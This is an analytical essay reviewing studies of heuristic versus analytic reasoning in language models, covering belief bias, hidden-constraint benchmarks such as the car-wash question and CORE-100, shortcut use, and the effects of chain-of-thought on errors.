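In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues repeated the belief-bias experiment with language models. They wrote new syllogisms in which belief and logic agreed or disagreed, plus versions with nonsense words, and gave them to people and five models, including DeepMind's Chinchilla and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. People and all the models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed. Most of the effect came from believable conclusions, which people and models tended to accept whether or not the argument was valid. People and three of the five models were more sensitive to validity when the conclusion was unbelievable. The 1983 experiments on people showed the same pattern, with validity changing the acceptance rate by 46 percentage points for unbelievable conclusions but only 18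 for believable ones.

The effect also depended on how hard the problem was. On one-step inferences, such as completing "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", people and models were usually right, and belief did not significantly affect their accuracy. On Wason's selection task, people and most of the models did better with a realistic rule, such as a minimum drinking age, than with an arbitrary one.

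These models learned to predict text, and nobody designed them to have two kinds of reasoning. They still reproduced the pattern that psychologists have cited as evidence for two processes in people. Either training produced two processes in the models too, or the pattern can occur without two processes.

A comparison of 14 newer models appears to show that belief bias is still common. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) started with 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each by replacing the main terms with nonsense words, switching the order of the premises, or both. They measured bias as a model's accuracy when belief and logic agree minus its accuracy when the two conflict. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points. It was 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, and about 1 point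 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B, which both judged more than 99% of the arguments correctly. Two models were more accurate when belief and logic conflicted.

The largest gaps probably have little to do with belief. Poddar and colleagues counted every nonsense conclusion as unbelievable, which made 122 of the 160 conclusions unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 items on which believability matched validity were invalid arguments, while 58 of the 78 conflict items were valid ones. A model that rejected every argument would therefore score 78% on the first set and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments and about 2% of the invalid ones. A model with those acceptance rates that ignored belief completely would have a gap of about 43 points. The same calculation for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking gives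 30 points, compared with its actual gap of 28. The negative gaps have a similar explanation, which is a tendency to accept arguments. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, accepted 93% of the valid arguments but also more than half of the invalid ones.

Belief may still have had some influence. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 32 points, and its acceptance rates account for only about 23 of them. A better test would compare each real-word syllogism with its nonsense-word version. Llama 3.2 3B gave both the same verdict 92% of the time, so the content seems to have had little effect on its verdicts.

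Poddar and colleagues also conclude that the strongest models are good at logic but struggle to judge plausibility. They base this on the models' answers, which matched the believability of the conclusions only about 52% of the time. But the prompt asked whether each conclusion followed from the premises. A model that judged validity perfectly would have matched believability on 82 of the 160 items, or 51%.

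The near-perfect scores of the strongest models fit both gating and a single process that gives logic a very large weight. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to vary the strength of the cue, which is hard with belief but easy with distance.

### The car-wash question at different distances

Li and colleagues did this with seven open models. After each question, their program added the word "Final:" where the model's answer would begin, and recorded the probabilities of "WALK" and "DRIVE" as the next word. The models wrote no reasoning first, so the results reflect their immediate preferences. The score s(d) is the log-odds of walking over driving at distance d, so a positive score means the model favoured walking.

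At 100 metres, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the car-wash question. Two similar scenarios involved a gas station 50 metres away and a tire shop 80 metres away. Across all three scenarios, with 18 prompts for each model, these six models were right in 9 of 108 cases. The seventh model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six car-wash wordings and on 16 of the 18 prompts overall.

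The researchers then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near and driving makes sense if it is far. Under gating, s(d) for the car wash should be flat and below zero, however steeply the coffee-shop curve falls. Under an additive shift, the car-wash curve should have the same shape as the coffee-shop curve but sit lower.

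| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average shift | Correlation of the two curves | First distance at which it prefers driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 0.97 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 0.97 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 0.80 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 0.96 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 0.96 | 1 km |
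| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 0.94 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 0.92 | 10 m |

In all seven models, the preference for walking to the car wash weakened with distance, much as it did for the coffee shop. The requirement lowered that preference by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. In the six models that failed, a short distance outweighed the requirement.

GPT-OSS-120B was right because it had only a weak preference for walking in the first place. Its curve also fell with distance, but even for coffee 10 metres away, its score was only +0.9, which means a probability of about 71% for walking. A modest shift was then enough to make "drive" the more likely answer at every distance. Qwen3-4B's shift was four times as large, but it still recommended walking because its preference for walking to nearby places was so strong. The size of a shift isn't strictly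 comparable between models, since some are more confident in general, but a correct answer here clearly didn't require the rule to control the choice.

The case for a constant shift is weaker than the case against gating. Two curves can be highly correlated and still have very different slopes. For Qwen3-8B, the requirement lowered the score by 8.8 at 10 metres but by only 4.9 on average. So the requirement seems to have reduced the influence of distance as well as lowering the curve, which is slightly closer to gating than a constant shift would be.

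Unlike the car-wash questions, the coffee-shop questions also don't mention a car, and the word "car" might make "drive" more likely even if the car didn't need to go anywhere. Part of the shift could therefore come from word association, as in hypothesis (c). A sweep of questions about collecting a gift card from the car wash would have been a closer control.

The shift also varied between scenarios. For Qwen3.5-27B, it was −2.4 for the car wash and −2.2 for the gas station, but only −0.2 for the tire shop. A general rule that a car has to be where someone will work on it should produce more similar shifts, but the tire-shop question is a poor test of whether the model applies such a rule, because the driver has a flat tire. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues use driving on a flat tire as an example of a plan that won't work.

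In another test, the researchers replaced either the distance or the purpose of the trip with other words. In the six models that failed, changing the distance affected the score 1.2 to 38 times as much as changing the purpose. The range is wide because the replacements weren't equivalent (changing "100m" to "100km" is a drastic edit, for example), and they treat the result as only a rough ranking.

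They got similar curves when they varied the price of a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service, or the distance someone would have to carry a heavy purchase. In these tests, though, the shift was usually large enough to produce the right answer at every value they tried. A model that only adds up cues can therefore look perfectly reliable if no cue in the test is strong enough to cause a wrong answer.

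The sweeps are evidence against the version of hypothesis (a) that predicts gating, at least for immediate answers. They are consistent with both hypothesis (b) and the parallel version of (a). Li and colleagues suggest probing and patching next.

### Accuracy and selectivity

Tests of hidden requirements often include only questions where the requirement applies. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), for example, has 100 trick questions in 20 categories, one of which resembles the car-wash question. In one question from that category, a boat needs repairing and the model must say whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. Eight Claude and GPT models averaged 40% on this category. Tang concludes, perhaps rightly, that models know such requirements but fail to use them in context. However, a model that always recommended taking the vehicle would pass both of Tang's published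 examples of this kind without considering the requirement.

Li and colleagues had the same problem with an earlier set of questions, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). It has 142 questions in which a hidden constraint applies, and 14 models answered them correctly 84% of the time on average. They did worst, at 62%, when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. They averaged between 82% and 93% on other kinds of constraint, such as a shop that is closed or doesn't offer the service. The researchers also varied the strength of the misleading cue in 19 scenarios. Accuracy rose from 70% with a strong cue to 76% with a medium one and 84% with a weak one, which also counts against gating.

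HOB also includes 141 rewritten questions in which the constraint no longer applies, and accuracy on these was only 74%. This suggests that some models had answered the original questions correctly because they favoured the cautious option. But when the researchers audited 100 of the pairs, only four were nearly identical apart from the constraint. The two versions differed in length by about ten words on average, and in the car-wash pair, the rewrite also replaced a road trip with a friend's birthday present. Any of these changes could have affected the answer.

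HOB's grading was another problem, because the language model that graded the answers was told the constraint. To see how much this could matter, the researchers had GPT-5.4 grade answers from a later benchmark in two ways. When they gave it only the question and the correct answer, it agreed with a simple scoring program on all 480 responses. When they also gave it the constraint from the original version of each question, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong on the questions where that constraint didn't apply. HOB's own grader probably did better, because its instructions for the rewritten questions noted that the constraint had been removed. Still, two people who regraded a sample of those answers agreed with it only 87% and 75% of the time.

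The later benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 scenarios, each in two versions that differ by a small edit. In one of them, someone has to move either a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp, which isn't. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of them agreed on the best action and the edit reversed it. They then measured selectivity:

S = P(constraint-respecting action when the constraint applies) − P(the same action when it does not)

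Selectivity is 1 for a model that always chooses to hire a van for a couch and to carry a lamp, and 0 for a model that treats couches and lamps alike.

Ten models answered each version seven times, using their default reasoning settings. Their selectivity ranged from 0.41 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout to 0.88 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the only model above the human raters' 0.87. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the same people's ratings determined which scenarios to keep. When the constraint was absent, the models still chose the action that would have satisfied it in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for the raters. Each model made this mistake more often than it missed a constraint that did apply.

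Accuracy on the conflict versions alone hides this. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on them, but it also applied the constraint in 18% of the trials where it was absent, which gave it a selectivity of 0.82 and fourth place. GPT-5.4 scored 92% on the conflict versions and 69% on the others, for a selectivity of 0.61. The average of those two scores is about 81%, so its accuracy on conflict items overstated its performance by 11 points. In general, the overstatement is half the difference between the two error rates:

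overstatement = ½ (rate of applying an absent constraint − rate of missing a real one)

The same flaw can make a prompt look better than it is. On HOB, an instruction to list the necessary conditions before answering raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts from 66% to 75%. On CORE-100, the same instruction slightly lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity, because the model applied absent constraints more often. Telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable lowered its selectivity much more, from 0.84 to 0.53, but barely changed its accuracy on the conflict versions.

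Hypothesis (c) predicted low selectivity, which most of these models don't have. They also almost never got both versions of a scenario wrong, such as by hiring a van for the lamp and carrying the couch. Counting each model's most frequent choice as its answer, this happened in one of 1,000 pairs. If the answers to the two versions had been unrelated, the models' error rates would have produced about 18 such pairs. It seems that each scenario creates an initial leaning and that the constraint shifts the choice in the right direction, but not always far enough.

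Stating the constraint also helped. When the researchers added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", all ten models chose correctly in at least 95% of trials. A clause of similar length about the couch's colour had almost no effect. Llama 4 Scout improved the most, from 80% to 97%, so many of its failures seem to have come from not inferring the constraint, rather than from inferring it and then not applying it. A word association could still explain part of this, since "too heavy to carry" is a strong hint against carrying. But covering 100 scenarios on different subjects would take many separate associations.

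The car-wash type of constraint, in which an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. The ten models averaged 73% accuracy on the conflict versions of these questions, and at least 92% for every other kind of constraint. The models chose driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car. GPT-OSS-120B, which had preferred driving in every wording of the car-wash question, was right on only 48% of trials with this type of constraint. The formats differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but its success with the car wash evidently didn't come from a general ability to handle such constraints.

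### Comparing rivers, cities and stadiums

A model may miss a hidden constraint because the constraint never enters its reasoning. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a task where it is easier to check whether a model has the relevant information. They asked ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to compare two items, such as which of two rivers was longer or which of two cities had more people. In separate prompts, they asked for the number for each item. The models would have been right more often if they had compared their own numbers.

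The researchers tested three shortcuts: choosing the more famous item, choosing according to the order of mention, and choosing the item whose name is more closely associated with words like "longest". In ordinary questions these often lead to the right answer, because a mountain may be famous for its height. Lehmann and colleagues therefore selected a balanced set of questions. In half of them the more famous item was the larger one, and in half it was the smaller one. They balanced the other two shortcuts in the same way, along with whether the model's own numbers gave the right answer, so that each factor varied independently of the rest. They could then measure the effect of each factor as a ratio:

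risk ratio = accuracy when the factor favours the correct answer / accuracy when it favours the wrong one

Order of mention was the strongest shortcut in every model. In Qwen3-1.7B the ratio was almost 2, so the model was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. The ratios for fame were between about 1.1 and 1.25, and those for word association were slightly lower. The ratio for the model's own numbers grew with model size, to about 1.5 in the largest model. In most of the smaller models, it was lower than the ratio for order.

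A statistical formula based only on the three shortcuts predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own numerical estimates did. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate estimates than some much larger models, yet did worse when they had to compare two items. Hypothesis (c) predicts this gap between knowing facts and using them. However, the models gave their estimates in a separate prompt. If a small model didn't recall a river's length when asked which river was longer, nothing conflicted with the shortcut.

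Lehmann and colleagues propose that models switch between two strategies, one based on numbers and one on shortcuts, and that larger models are better at choosing between them. When the two strategies disagreed, the 32-billion-parameter models tended to follow their numbers if the numbers were far apart and the shortcuts if the numbers were close or unreliable. The smallest models hardly made this distinction. But a single process that added up cues would produce the same pattern without choosing a strategy, because a large difference between two numbers is a stronger cue than a small one and more likely to outweigh shortcuts such as fame or order.

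They also infer that the models used little besides the numbers and the shortcuts, because few choices disagreed with both. But with only two possible answers, a model that chose at random would match at least one of two unrelated predictions three-quarters of the time. They acknowledge that they studied only the models' outputs, and suggest changing the numbers stored inside a model to see whether its comparisons change.

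### An instruction against repeated examples

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) varies how often a cue appears, whereas tests that use distance can vary how strong it is. In the paper's simplest test, a user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". The conversation then includes between 1 and 50 earlier answers that the experimenters wrote in the model's name, all of which say "EU", before the user asks a new question. If the instruction alone determined whether the model followed these examples, the number of examples would make no difference.

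On five instructions to repeat a fixed word or sentence, most of the 13 models followed the instruction no more than half the time once there were three opposing examples. Averaged over all numbers of examples, the rate ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. The Llama model still followed the instruction 95% of the time after 50 examples, which looks a lot like gating. However, on tasks that called for longer answers, such as translating questions into Russian after a series of translations into French, it averaged 70% and dropped to half or less by the 22nd example.

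The content of the instruction also mattered. When Claude Opus 4.6 was told to write "The earth is round" or "I love being helpful" and the examples gave the opposite sentence, it followed the instruction 87% of the time. When the instruction asked for the opposite sentence and the examples gave the true or friendly one, it followed the instruction only 6% of the time. If it always wrote one of the two sentences, it wrote the true or friendly one about 90% of the time, whichever one the instruction asked for. Someone who tested only the first version would have concluded that the model was good at following instructions, just as someone who tested only conflict items might conclude that a model understands constraints.

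It's also debatable whether following the examples is a mistake. If a user asks for Russian and then accepts dozens of French translations without complaint, the user may well want French. In one reply, Hermes-4 70B, a model from Nous Research, reasoned this way and decided that the instruction must have been an error. To test this explanation, Camassa and Shiller told six models that the earlier answers had been fixed in advance. Five then followed the instruction more often, but the size of the improvement varied. Gemma 3 12B rose from 14% to 54%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rose only from 7% to 11%. So some models may have treated the examples as evidence of what the user wanted, but this can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%. The researchers attribute this to noise from the smaller number of trials, but with 15 trials for each number of examples, such a large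 drop would rarely happen by chance.

The form of the answers also had a strong effect. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 followed the "USA" instruction 10% of the time. When it instead had to write a few sentences about a random animal or place, with examples on the other topic, it followed the instruction 79% and 94% of the time. When it had to read and classify each question but answer in one word, it did so only 17% of the time. The variety of the answers therefore seems to matter more than whether the model has to think about the question. Camassa and Shiller suggest that parts of the network that copy repeated text compete with parts that represent the task, and that copying is strongest when every answer is the same word. This would be a form of hypothesis (a), with copying as the heuristic process, but they didn't look inside the models to test it. A single process that gave more weight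 to exact repetition could produce the same results.

One reply is hard to explain as a reasonable inference about what the user wanted. With eight examples of "EU" in the conversation, Hermes-4 70B wrote that the earlier answers were mistakes and that every answer from now on should be "USA", then answered "EU". When Gemma2 27B failed to press an untried button, its action matched the last line of its reasoning, but Hermes-4 reached the right conclusion and then contradicted it. Camassa and Shiller present this reply as an example and don't report how often such replies occurred.

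## Immediate answers compared with answers after written reasoning

Many researchers treat a model's immediate answer as heuristic thinking and its chain of thought as analytic thinking. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explicitly equates "system 1" with immediate responses or short chains of thought and "system 2" with long ones. If this is right, a model that reasons for longer before it answers should rely less on heuristics.

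Equating a model's immediate answers with heuristic reasoning, and its answers after written reasoning with analytical reasoning, borrows from experiments in which time limits and memory load made people's answers less logical. Instructing a model to answer at once removes text that it would have written and then used as input. It doesn't occupy the model with another task, as rehearsing a list of digits occupies a person. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so if the reasoned answer is better, the extra computation and input may be enough to explain the improvement.

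Equating immediate answers with heuristic processing and written reasoning with analytical processing could also be wrong in either direction. A model might apply a rule correctly in a single pass, or follow a shortcut at every step of a long chain of thought. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tried to justify the equation by having six models count letters in words. Accuracy was 80.3% with reasoning switched off and 99.3% with reasoning set to high, and most of the improvement came on made-up words, whose letter counts the models couldn't have memorised. But this only shows that written steps help with a task that has steps. Most of the immediate answers were right, and the mistakes don't reveal a heuristic because counting letters isn't a conflict item, in which a heuristic would suggest a particular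 wrong answer.

### Trick questions with and without written steps

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) did use conflict items. Its 150 questions are modelled on the cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles that seem easier than they are. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat alone would cost $1.10.

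They gave these questions to people and to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT. The smallest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. Larger models gave the tempting wrong answer more often, but the ChatGPT models mostly avoided it.

| Who answered, and how | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
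| GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| ChatGPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% | 2% |

GPT-3 wrote out its steps only when told to use algebra. With that instruction, its wrong heuristic answers fell by 51 percentage points, but correct answers rose by only 23 points and other mistakes rose by the remaining 28.

The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their steps without being asked, which Hagendorff and colleagues compare to a person using a notepad. When the researchers told the models to give the shortest possible answer, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before and ChatGPT-4 did only slightly worse. So an immediate answer to a conflict item can be correct most of the time. But ChatGPT-4 did return to some of the tempting wrong answers, which suggests that the shortcut still influenced it somewhat and that writing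 out the steps had been outweighing that influence.

A correct immediate answer doesn't have to come from an analytic process either. When Hagendorff and colleagues showed GPT-3 solved examples of the same type before each question, its accuracy on one type rose from 2% to 92% after two examples. The answer to that type was a length of time already given in the question. For questions like the bat and ball, 30 examples raised accuracy from 0% to 78%, and the model could answer these by subtracting the known difference from the total and halving the result. It may have learned a better shortcut for each type. Hagendorff and colleagues say that GPT-3's tempting answers can only come from a process like System 1, because a language model has no machinery for deliberating within a pass. Their experiments didn't test this assumption about the architecture.

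GPT-3 was also given questions with a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). It noticed the problem 18% of the time, and 54% when told to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions. The improvement may have come mostly from being told what to look for rather than from extra reasoning.

A model's preference between the two answers can also change during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model switched back and forth between the tempting and correct answers to such puzzles during training. The 7-billion-parameter model mostly kept to the tempting answer on the bat-and-ball question. The paper describes the switching as a hop between System 1 and System 2 thinking. However, a single process weighing two nearly balanced cues could also switch back and forth because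 of small changes in the weights.

The famous puzzles probably appear many times in current models' training data, so Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, disguised well-known probability puzzles and added some of their own. They tested eight recent models, each with and without a chain of thought. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook exercises but 59% on 20 counterintuitive puzzles. The best result on the puzzles was 84%, from ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning. Nearly every model did better with a chain of thought, and the benefit was larger on the puzzles than on the exercises. The equation predicts this result, although the puzzles may also have needed more calculation.

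One puzzle resembles the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that doesn't hide the car, and the contestant should then switch. In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, which the contestant wants. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, always opens another door with a sheep behind it, and this time reveals the ordinary one. The host was certain to do so if the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, but had only an even chance if it hides the car. The contestant's door is therefore twice as likely to hide the valuable sheep as the car, so the contestant should stay. Several models recommended switching, as if repeating the solution to the original problem.

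### Shortcuts within a chain of thought

Models also use heuristics while writing out their steps. In *First Heuristic Then Rational*, Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) used problems like this one: Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. To find how many apples Judy has, a model needs Peggy's number and then Walter's. The sentence about Judy's mother is a distractor, but a model that chooses sentences by their overlap with the question may use it because it contains the name "Judy".

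The researchers added one distractor to each problem. It mentioned the name in the question to test word overlap, came first in the text to test position, or contained the word "not" to test negation, because earlier work suggested that models avoid such sentences. A control distractor had none of these features. On ordinary school maths problems, word overlap had by far the clearest effect. It raised the share of problems in which Google's PaLM 2 used the distractor from 18% to 58%, and GPT-4's share from 21% to 36%. Putting the distractor first raised the share by only 1.3 points in three of the four models, or one problem out of the 76 or so that the percentages imply. Negation made Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 less likely to use the distractor but had little or no effect on PaLM 2 or GPT-4.

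In the main experiment, each problem took five steps. At every step, one sentence led towards the answer and a similar one, the distractor, led nowhere. The experimenters supplied the correct earlier steps. The models chose the distractor more often when more steps remained, typically more than half the time when they were far from the answer. PaLM 2 and GPT-4 showed the clearest decline in distractor choices as they got closer. Aoki and colleagues conclude that models can plan only a few steps ahead, so they begin with heuristics and switch to rational choices near the end.

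The limit on planning is plausible, but the switch is less certain. To recognise the right sentence, a model has to work back from the question, which takes fewer links when fewer steps remain. A single process could combine word overlap with whatever it had worked out about relevance, and the relevance cue would get stronger as the answer got closer. The researchers also left out the first and last steps, so the trend covers only three steps. Using a distractor isn't necessarily a mistake, because a model that works out how many apples Judy's mother has can still give the right number for Judy.

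All four models date from 2023 or early 2024, before reasoning models were common, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in current systems. But if word overlap helps determine which step a model writes next, a chain of thought isn't purely analytical, even when it leads to the right answer.

In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) separated the style of reasoning from its length. They collected 2,000 questions based on ten known heuristics, each with an intuitive answer and an analytic one. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, and cognitive scientists checked them and revised about a fifth. The analytic answers were much longer, so the researchers had GPT-4o adjust the lengths until both kinds averaged between 82 and 84 tokens. They then trained copies of two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to prefer either the intuitive or the analytic answers.

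The copies trained on analytic answers were better at arithmetic. On one set of simple word problems, Llama scored 94% after analytic training, 77% after intuitive training and 91% with neither. The intuitive copies did better on common-sense questions, but usually by only a few points. The largest gap was on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require unstated steps, where the intuitive copy scored 68% and the analytic copy 61%. With a different training method, these scores were almost equal. Some of the analytic copies' mistakes are debatable. When the question was what a kindergarten teacher does before nap time, one copy's answer was "encourage quiet behavior", but the benchmark's answer was "tell a story".

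When the models only had to reason about a question, both kinds of copy wrote roughly the same amount, so the difference in accuracy didn't depend on how much they wrote at that stage. Chains of thought of the same length can therefore be more or less analytic.

The researchers also trained seven copies of a model on mixtures of the two kinds of answer. Accuracy changed gradually with the mixture, and they conclude that models reason on a continuous spectrum. But accuracy is an average over many questions, so it would also change gradually if a copy used one of two distinct styles on each question and the mixture only changed how often it used each.

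### Reasoning settings and human biases

A more direct test is to ask the same model the same question with different amounts of reasoning. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, did this with 30 business decisions covering six human biases. Each decision came in a neutral version and a version with a feature that should make no difference, such as an irrelevant number. Models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options, and Kraishan calculated:

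bias score = k × (average choice with the feature − average choice without it) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options, and k is set to 1 or −1 so that a positive score means a change in the direction typical of people.

Kraishan tested seven models from four families, comparing reasoning models with versions that answered without reasoning. The reasoning models' absolute bias scores were 0.031 higher on average, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the scores either, but the amount of reasoning varied little. Claude Haiku 4.5's average rose only from 437 to 620 tokens when Kraishan raised the limit from 1,024 to 8,192. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit.

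The overall score is also a poor measure of heuristic thinking. The models showed the same bias as people only for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. The largest scores in magnitude were for loss aversion (−0.59) and framing (−0.34), where the models showed the opposite of the human bias. Kraishan suggests that a model choosing the highest expected value would produce the loss-aversion result. If so, the overall score counts a sensible choice as a bias, and better reasoning could increase it.

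Anchoring is the more useful test. Its average score was 0.16, about one and a half steps on the 11-option scale, and didn't fall as the models reasoned for longer. Telling the models to restate every number in the question lowered the score by 0.015, about a tenth, but this was not statistically significant. With only five anchoring questions, the test could have missed a modest benefit from longer reasoning. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a few hundred tokens of reasoning will correct an anchored estimate.

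Halimeh and colleagues found that reasoning weakened one kind of influence on models' choices and strengthened another. They tested 3,600 agents (models that operate software on a user's behalf) by having them buy groceries from a simulated online shop. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories. The shop preselected one product for some agents and, for others, labeled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product was preselected or labeled, so an agent that ignored this would choose that product about half the time.

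Agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time with reasoning off and 86% with reasoning set to high. They chose the product with the satisfaction label 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it. The effect of reasoning varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning but only 48% with it, as expected if it ignored the preselection. GPT-5.4-mini chose the product with the satisfaction label 91% of the time without reasoning and 99% with it.

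Halimeh and colleagues classify preselection as an influence on automatic thinking and the label as an influence on reflective thinking, and conclude that reasoning changes which influence works. A simpler explanation is that a single process weighs both cues, and its weighting could change once the model has written about them. Customer satisfaction is evidence about a product, whereas preselection by a shop is weak evidence at best. Someone who thought about the choice might well give more weight to the label and less to the preselection, and relying more on the label need not be a bias. The settings may also not fully separate answers with reasoning from answers without it, because the software that controlled the browser recorded reasons for each decision, and agents with reasoning off may have written some too.

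### Longer reasoning with worse answers

If written reasoning were always analytic, and analytic reasoning were usually correct, longer reasoning should rarely lower accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that accuracy on standard arithmetic problems stayed high as models reasoned for longer. The researchers concluded that existing tests were missing cases in which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, and designed five tasks to find them.

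Misleading material appears to be one such condition. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared their accuracy. Without misleading material, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. With it, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model. The study compared answers to the same question, so the result can't be explained by harder questions producing longer answers. But it didn't control how long the models reasoned, and a model may write more because it has already made a mistake and is trying to correct it.

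Avena and colleagues added a user's wrong opinion to each probability problem. The wrong answer alone lowered accuracy by an average of 11% relative to the original score, and a wrong answer with an invented justification lowered it by 7%. When the justification was a mistaken answer written by a strong model, accuracy fell by 34%. Chain-of-thought reasoning gave no clear protection. So plausible reasoning in the context can lead a model to the wrong answer even when the model then reasons for itself. A model's own early mistakes could have a similar effect, because they become input to everything it writes afterwards.

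### What happens to the first guess

Better answers after reasoning could mean that the heuristic no longer has any influence, or that it still has some but not enough to determine the answer. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of a model's immediate guess in its later reasoning. They had reasoning models answer each question 64 times without reasoning, then compared these guesses with the answer the same model gave after reasoning normally.

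Reasoning usually improved the answers, often by a large margin. On a Chinese-language letter-counting task, DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right 56% of the time, and its reasoned answer 99% of the time. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the figures were 3% and 77%. The models also wrote more when their guesses disagreed with their final answer. In the main results, they used 21% to 43% more tokens on the half of the questions with the larger disagreement than on the other half. Harder questions could produce the same pattern, so Dang and colleagues checked how long the models took to first reach an answer. This was about the same whether the guess was close or far off. The extra text came afterwards, when the models rechecked their answers. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 guessed that "strawberry" contains two r's, then counted three, expressed doubt about the result and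 counted again.

To test whether the guess caused the rechecking, the researchers removed the question from a 14-billion-parameter model's context as soon as the model had found an answer. The remaining reasoning became 31% to 53% shorter, while accuracy hardly changed on letter counting and rose on harder tasks. The researchers argue that the question had been bringing the guess back. However, a model that can't see the question can't check its answer against it, and would probably write less even if it had never made a guess.

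Their other experiment is more convincing because it changed the guess. They took 500 letter-counting questions on which the model had guessed well and trained it on false statements about the answers. They trained a comparison model on false statements about other questions. On the 500 questions, the misled model wrote 455 tokens on average and was right 83% of the time, compared with 355 tokens and 90% for the comparison model. Training on true statements about questions with bad guesses had the opposite effect, reducing the average length from 601 tokens to 412 and raising accuracy from 67% to 77%. The training may have changed what the model wrote as it counted, as well as its first guess. But the misled model still usually gave the right answer, so its written count must often have outweighed the false statements it had learned.

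On these tasks, reasoning mostly outweighs the first guess without removing it. Anchoring seems to influence the answer just as much after reasoning. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes closest to replacing a heuristic, since preselection had no visible effect on its choices when it reasoned. But the same model followed the preselection when reasoning was off, so the tendency was still in the model.

This outcome resembles the default-interventionist account of human thinking, in which a heuristic answer comes first and analytic reasoning may change it. It would support hypothesis (a) if the model holds the guess as a separate answer while it reasons. Dang and colleagues obtained the guesses by making the model answer early in separate runs, so their behavioural results also fit hypothesis (b). On that reading, the question favours one answer, the written steps favour another, and a single process weighs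 the two each time the model either stops or continues reasoning.

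## Testing whether a model's stated reasons are its real reasons

Dang and colleagues had to change a model's first guess and see what the model then wrote to find out whether the guess had influenced its reasoning. Reading the model's stated rationale would be much easier, but that only works if the rationale is accurate. Some researchers do trust such rationales. For example, Liu and colleagues cited GPT-4's remark about adjusting an order as evidence that an analytical and a heuristic module had competed.

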